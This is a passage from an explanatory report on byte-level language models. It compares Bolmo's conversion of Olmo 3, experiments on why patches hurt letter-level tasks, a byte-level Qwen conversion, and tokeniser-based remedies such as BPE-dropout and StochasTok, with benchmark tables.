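Training a strong byte-level model from scratch is expensive, and token-based models keep improving in the meantime. *Bolmo* (2025) describes a cheaper method called "byteifying". Its developers started from Olmo 3 7B, an open token-based model from the research institute Ai2, and replaced the parts that deal with tokens. The journal *Nature* published the work in October 2026.

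Bolmo processes text in four steps:

1. A small network, the local encoder, reads the bytes in order and produces one vector for each.
2. A boundary predictor compares each byte's vector with the next one and gives the pair a score from 0 (same direction) to 1 (opposite directions). A high score ends the patch.
3. The model combines the vectors in each patch into one, and Olmo 3's original layers process the result.
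4. A second small network, the local decoder, turns the output back into bytes and predicts the next one.

Step 2 looks one byte ahead, which BLT and H-Net don't do. Suppose a text begins "the flower". If the next letters are "bed", the sensible place to cut is after the r, but if the next letter is s, the patch should continue. A predictor that can't look ahead must treat both cases the same. Tokenisers look ahead because they split the whole text before the model starts. When Bolmo writes, the next byte doesn't exist yet, so with each byte the decoder also predicts whether the patch ends. It chooses among 512 options, two for each of the 256 byte values.

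The conversion has two stages. In the first, the developers kept Olmo 3's layers fixed and trained only the new parts to imitate what they replaced. This training used about 43 billion bytes. The boundary predictor learned to cut where Olmo's tokeniser does, with over 99 per cent accuracy. The encoder learned to produce vectors that had the same effect as Olmo's embeddings after four layers. The decoder learned to match Olmo's probabilities. For example, if Olmo gives " mat" a probability of 0.41, the probabilities of its four bytes and of the patch ending after them should multiply to 0.41.

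In the second stage, they trained the whole network on another 173 billion bytes so the original layers could start using the spelling. According to LMU Munich, the conversion takes less than 1 per cent of the training that such a model normally needs.

The developers also gave the original, unconverted Olmo 3 the same amount of second-stage training on the same data. The table shows average scores in per cent. The character tasks come from CUTE, a set of English exercises such as inserting or swapping letters, and EXECUTE, which extends them to other languages.

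| Test | Olmo 3 | Olmo 3 with the same extra training | Bolmo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character tasks | 56.0 | 71.0 | 75.1 |
| Code | 39.5 | 37.8 | 40.7 |
| Mathematics | 55.3 | 49.8 | 48.9 |
| Science questions, multiple choice | 66.3 | 66.1 | 65.5 |
| Other questions, multiple choice | 77.7 | 76.6 | 75.8 |
| Questions with written answers | 72.4 | 71.7 | 70.9 |

Ai2's *Introducing Bolmo* (2025) highlights the gain of nearly twenty points on character tasks. But Olmo 3 gained 15 of those points while keeping its tokeniser, so reading bytes accounts for only about 4. The rest came from practice on extra training data, which included 75 million tokens of exercises much like those in CUTE, built from 150,000 words that don't appear in the test. The developers report that their byte-level models did not learn these skills in such a short training run without the exercises.

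Bolmo's losses also look smaller when compared with the middle column. Its mathematics score fell by 6.4 points, but the unconverted model's fell by 5.5, probably because the extra training used a narrower mix of text than Olmo's original training.

Bolmo writes about 125 bytes per second, compared with about 150 for Olmo 3. It can become faster than Olmo 3 if its developers train it to use longer patches of about 6.6 bytes each. Longer patches don't require a larger vocabulary, as longer tokens do. A token-based model has to compute a score for every vocabulary entry at each step, which limits how long its tokens can get.

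Bolmo can also reuse training done on the original model. The developers took the difference between the parameters of Olmo 3 and those of a version trained to follow instructions, and added it to Bolmo's main layers. This raised Bolmo's score on an instruction-following test from 31.1 to 67.4 per cent, compared with 66.9 per cent for the token-based version.

### Why byte-level models still get letters wrong

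Bolmo gets more than a fifth of the CUTE exercises wrong. *Bolmo* reports that three earlier byte-level models of similar size scored between 50.8 and 54.2 per cent, below the token-based Olmo 3's 56.9 per cent.

Edman and Fraser blame the patches, because once a network has combined the letters of a word into one vector, its main layers have the same difficulty as a model that reads tokens. To test this, they trained small 24-layer models from scratch on 4 billion words of English, varying which layers worked on bytes and which on whole words. They then trained each model further in two ways, once on character exercises alone and once on ordinary text with 1 per cent of such exercises mixed in. The table gives each model's average of the two CUTE scores and its writing speed relative to the first model.

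| Design | Character tasks | Writing speed |
|---|---|---|
| All layers work on bytes | 76.6% | 1.00 |
| 18 word layers, alternating with byte layers | 68.1% | 1.87 |
| 18 word layers in one block, as in BLT and Bolmo | 54.9% | 1.87 |
| Ordinary tokens | 39.7% | 3.62 |

Tests on a set of smaller models with 12 layers separated the two halves of a layer, attention and the feed-forward block. With ten layers working on words, the model scored 0.1 per cent. When those ten layers used attention over bytes but feed-forward blocks over words, the score rose to 44.0 per cent, while the reverse arrangement reached only 2.6 per cent. Attention is how a layer looks up an individual letter, which would explain why it matters so much more.

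The experiment is good evidence that patches make letters harder to use, but patches can't be the whole explanation. EvaByte, one of the three earlier models in the Bolmo comparison, has no patches and scored 50.8 per cent on CUTE. Edman and Fraser also trained their models directly on the exercises, so the scores measure how easily each design learns the skill rather than how much of it comes from ordinary text.

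Edman and Fraser report that ordinary token-based models score close to 100 per cent on Amharic character tasks when the prompt contains a few examples, although their training data contains hardly any Amharic. The tokeniser leaves the script as single bytes, so the models probably do well because they have no familiar words to rebuild. That would also fit the earlier experiments in which separate letters did not help models count in English, where they do rebuild words.

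### One byte, one token

Zhang and colleagues converted a much larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, to read bytes without using patches. Its BPE vocabulary starts from the 256 byte values, so each byte already had an embedding. They deleted every merged token and kept the bytes and a few special tokens, which cut the vocabulary from 248,320 entries to 384. This alone removed about 2.5 billion parameters from the input and output tables.

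The model then had to learn to read again, because it had never received 99.4 per cent of the Chinese characters as bytes. Training took 178.6 hours on eight H200 chips. After a first stage on dictionary entries and conversations, the model could read Chinese but failed all 12 questions that asked for the Chinese equivalent of an English term, although it could still answer in English. After a second stage on mostly Wikipedia text, it answered all 12 correctly.

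Without written reasoning, the byte version scored 84.0 per cent on CUTE and 93.9 per cent on Chinese character tasks, compared with 75.2 and 81.6 per cent for the original. Any difference was too small to detect on four of seven general tests, but the byte version scored 4 to 6 points lower on the other three. It also became worse at recalling how a Chinese character is pronounced or how many strokes it has, and written reasoning did not restore this ability. The original model may have stored these facts under the character's own token.

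Using bytes made the model much slower. Each forward pass took as long as before but produced only a third to a fifth as much text, and reading an input of 64,000 bytes took 6.5 times as long. The slowdown would have been larger in an ordinary transformer, since three quarters of this model's layers use a mechanism whose computation grows only in proportion to the input's length. Generating bytes separately can also produce a sequence that isn't a valid character, so the software has to guard against that.

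Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Byte Language Models*, make the most optimistic case for plain bytes. They found that byte transformers consistently outperformed token-based ones as the models grew, with the help of a special training method and extra embeddings for groups of bytes. The byte models learned to gather information at positions that resemble the ends of text segments, much as token-based models gather information about a word at its last token. Restricting up to a quarter of the middle layers to these positions did not harm performance, so a byte-level model might save some computation without patches designed in advance. But the paper compares models by size, and the byte models use more computation because their sequences are longer, so the results don't show that bytes are better for the same amount of computation.

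### Remedies that keep the tokeniser

Developers can also teach a token-based model more about spelling by varying how words are split during training. BPE-dropout, which Provilkov and colleagues proposed for translation in 2019, skips some merges at random. With the toy vocabulary from the start of this report, "lowest" normally becomes low·est. Skipping the merge l+o gives l·o·w·est, and skipping es+t gives low·es·t. Training therefore includes the same word in several forms, and learning the letters in the tokens helps the model recognise what those forms have in common.

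StochasTok, which Sims and colleagues introduced in 2025, takes tokenised text and replaces randomly chosen tokens with two shorter tokens that spell the same string, such as "ber" and "ry" for "berry". It needs only the tokeniser's vocabulary, and developers can apply it to a finished model with some further training. Sims and colleagues report large improvements at counting letters, finding strings inside words and multi-digit arithmetic, though mainly in small models. Both methods lengthen the training text somewhat, but the finished model reads normal tokens and runs at its usual speed.

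*Kronecker Embeddings* keeps the tokeniser but changes the input layer, so that the network builds each token's embedding from its bytes instead of looking up a learned row. Tokens with similar spellings therefore start out with related embeddings, and the sequence stays the same length.

A different remedy leaves the model unchanged and deals with text that ends partway through what would have been one token. If a user types "The cat sat on the " with a space at the end, the tokeniser makes that space a token of its own. In the training text, the space before "mat" was nearly always part of the token " mat", so the model has rarely seen a separate space followed by "mat" and may continue badly. This is called the prompt boundary problem, and it is why guides advise users not to end a prompt with a space. It also affects code and Chinese, where a prompt can easily stop in the middle of a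 would-be token.

Software can avoid the problem by sampling one byte at a time. It sets the final space aside, runs the model on "The cat sat on the" and considers only tokens that begin with a space. With the illustrative probabilities used earlier, " mat" has 0.41, " floor" 0.19 and " sofa" 0.11. The software adds up the probabilities of all tokens with the same next letter, so m gets at least 0.41, f at least 0.19 and s at least 0.11. If it picks m, it keeps only the tokens that start with " m" and repeats the procedure for the next letter. The text continues as if the user had not typed the space. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the model still computes with tokens internally, so the method does not teach it any spelling.

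### Tokenisers in the leading models

No leading model of 2026 is publicly known to have dropped its tokeniser. In October, LMU Munich wrote that byte-level models were not yet a viable alternative in practice, and Cartesia, which wants to replace tokenisers, wrote that language models still rely on them. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, Anthropic replaced one tokeniser with another. Companies publish little about the design of their closed models, so one of them may have dropped its tokeniser without announcing it.

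The extra computation probably explains much of this. A model that spells out "strawberry" with a running count writes about 20 extra tokens, and only when someone asks about the letters. A byte-level model without patches processes about 800 extra positions for every 200 tokens of English, whether or not the letters matter. Patches avoid most of that computation, but in Edman and Fraser's experiments they also removed much of the advantage on letters.
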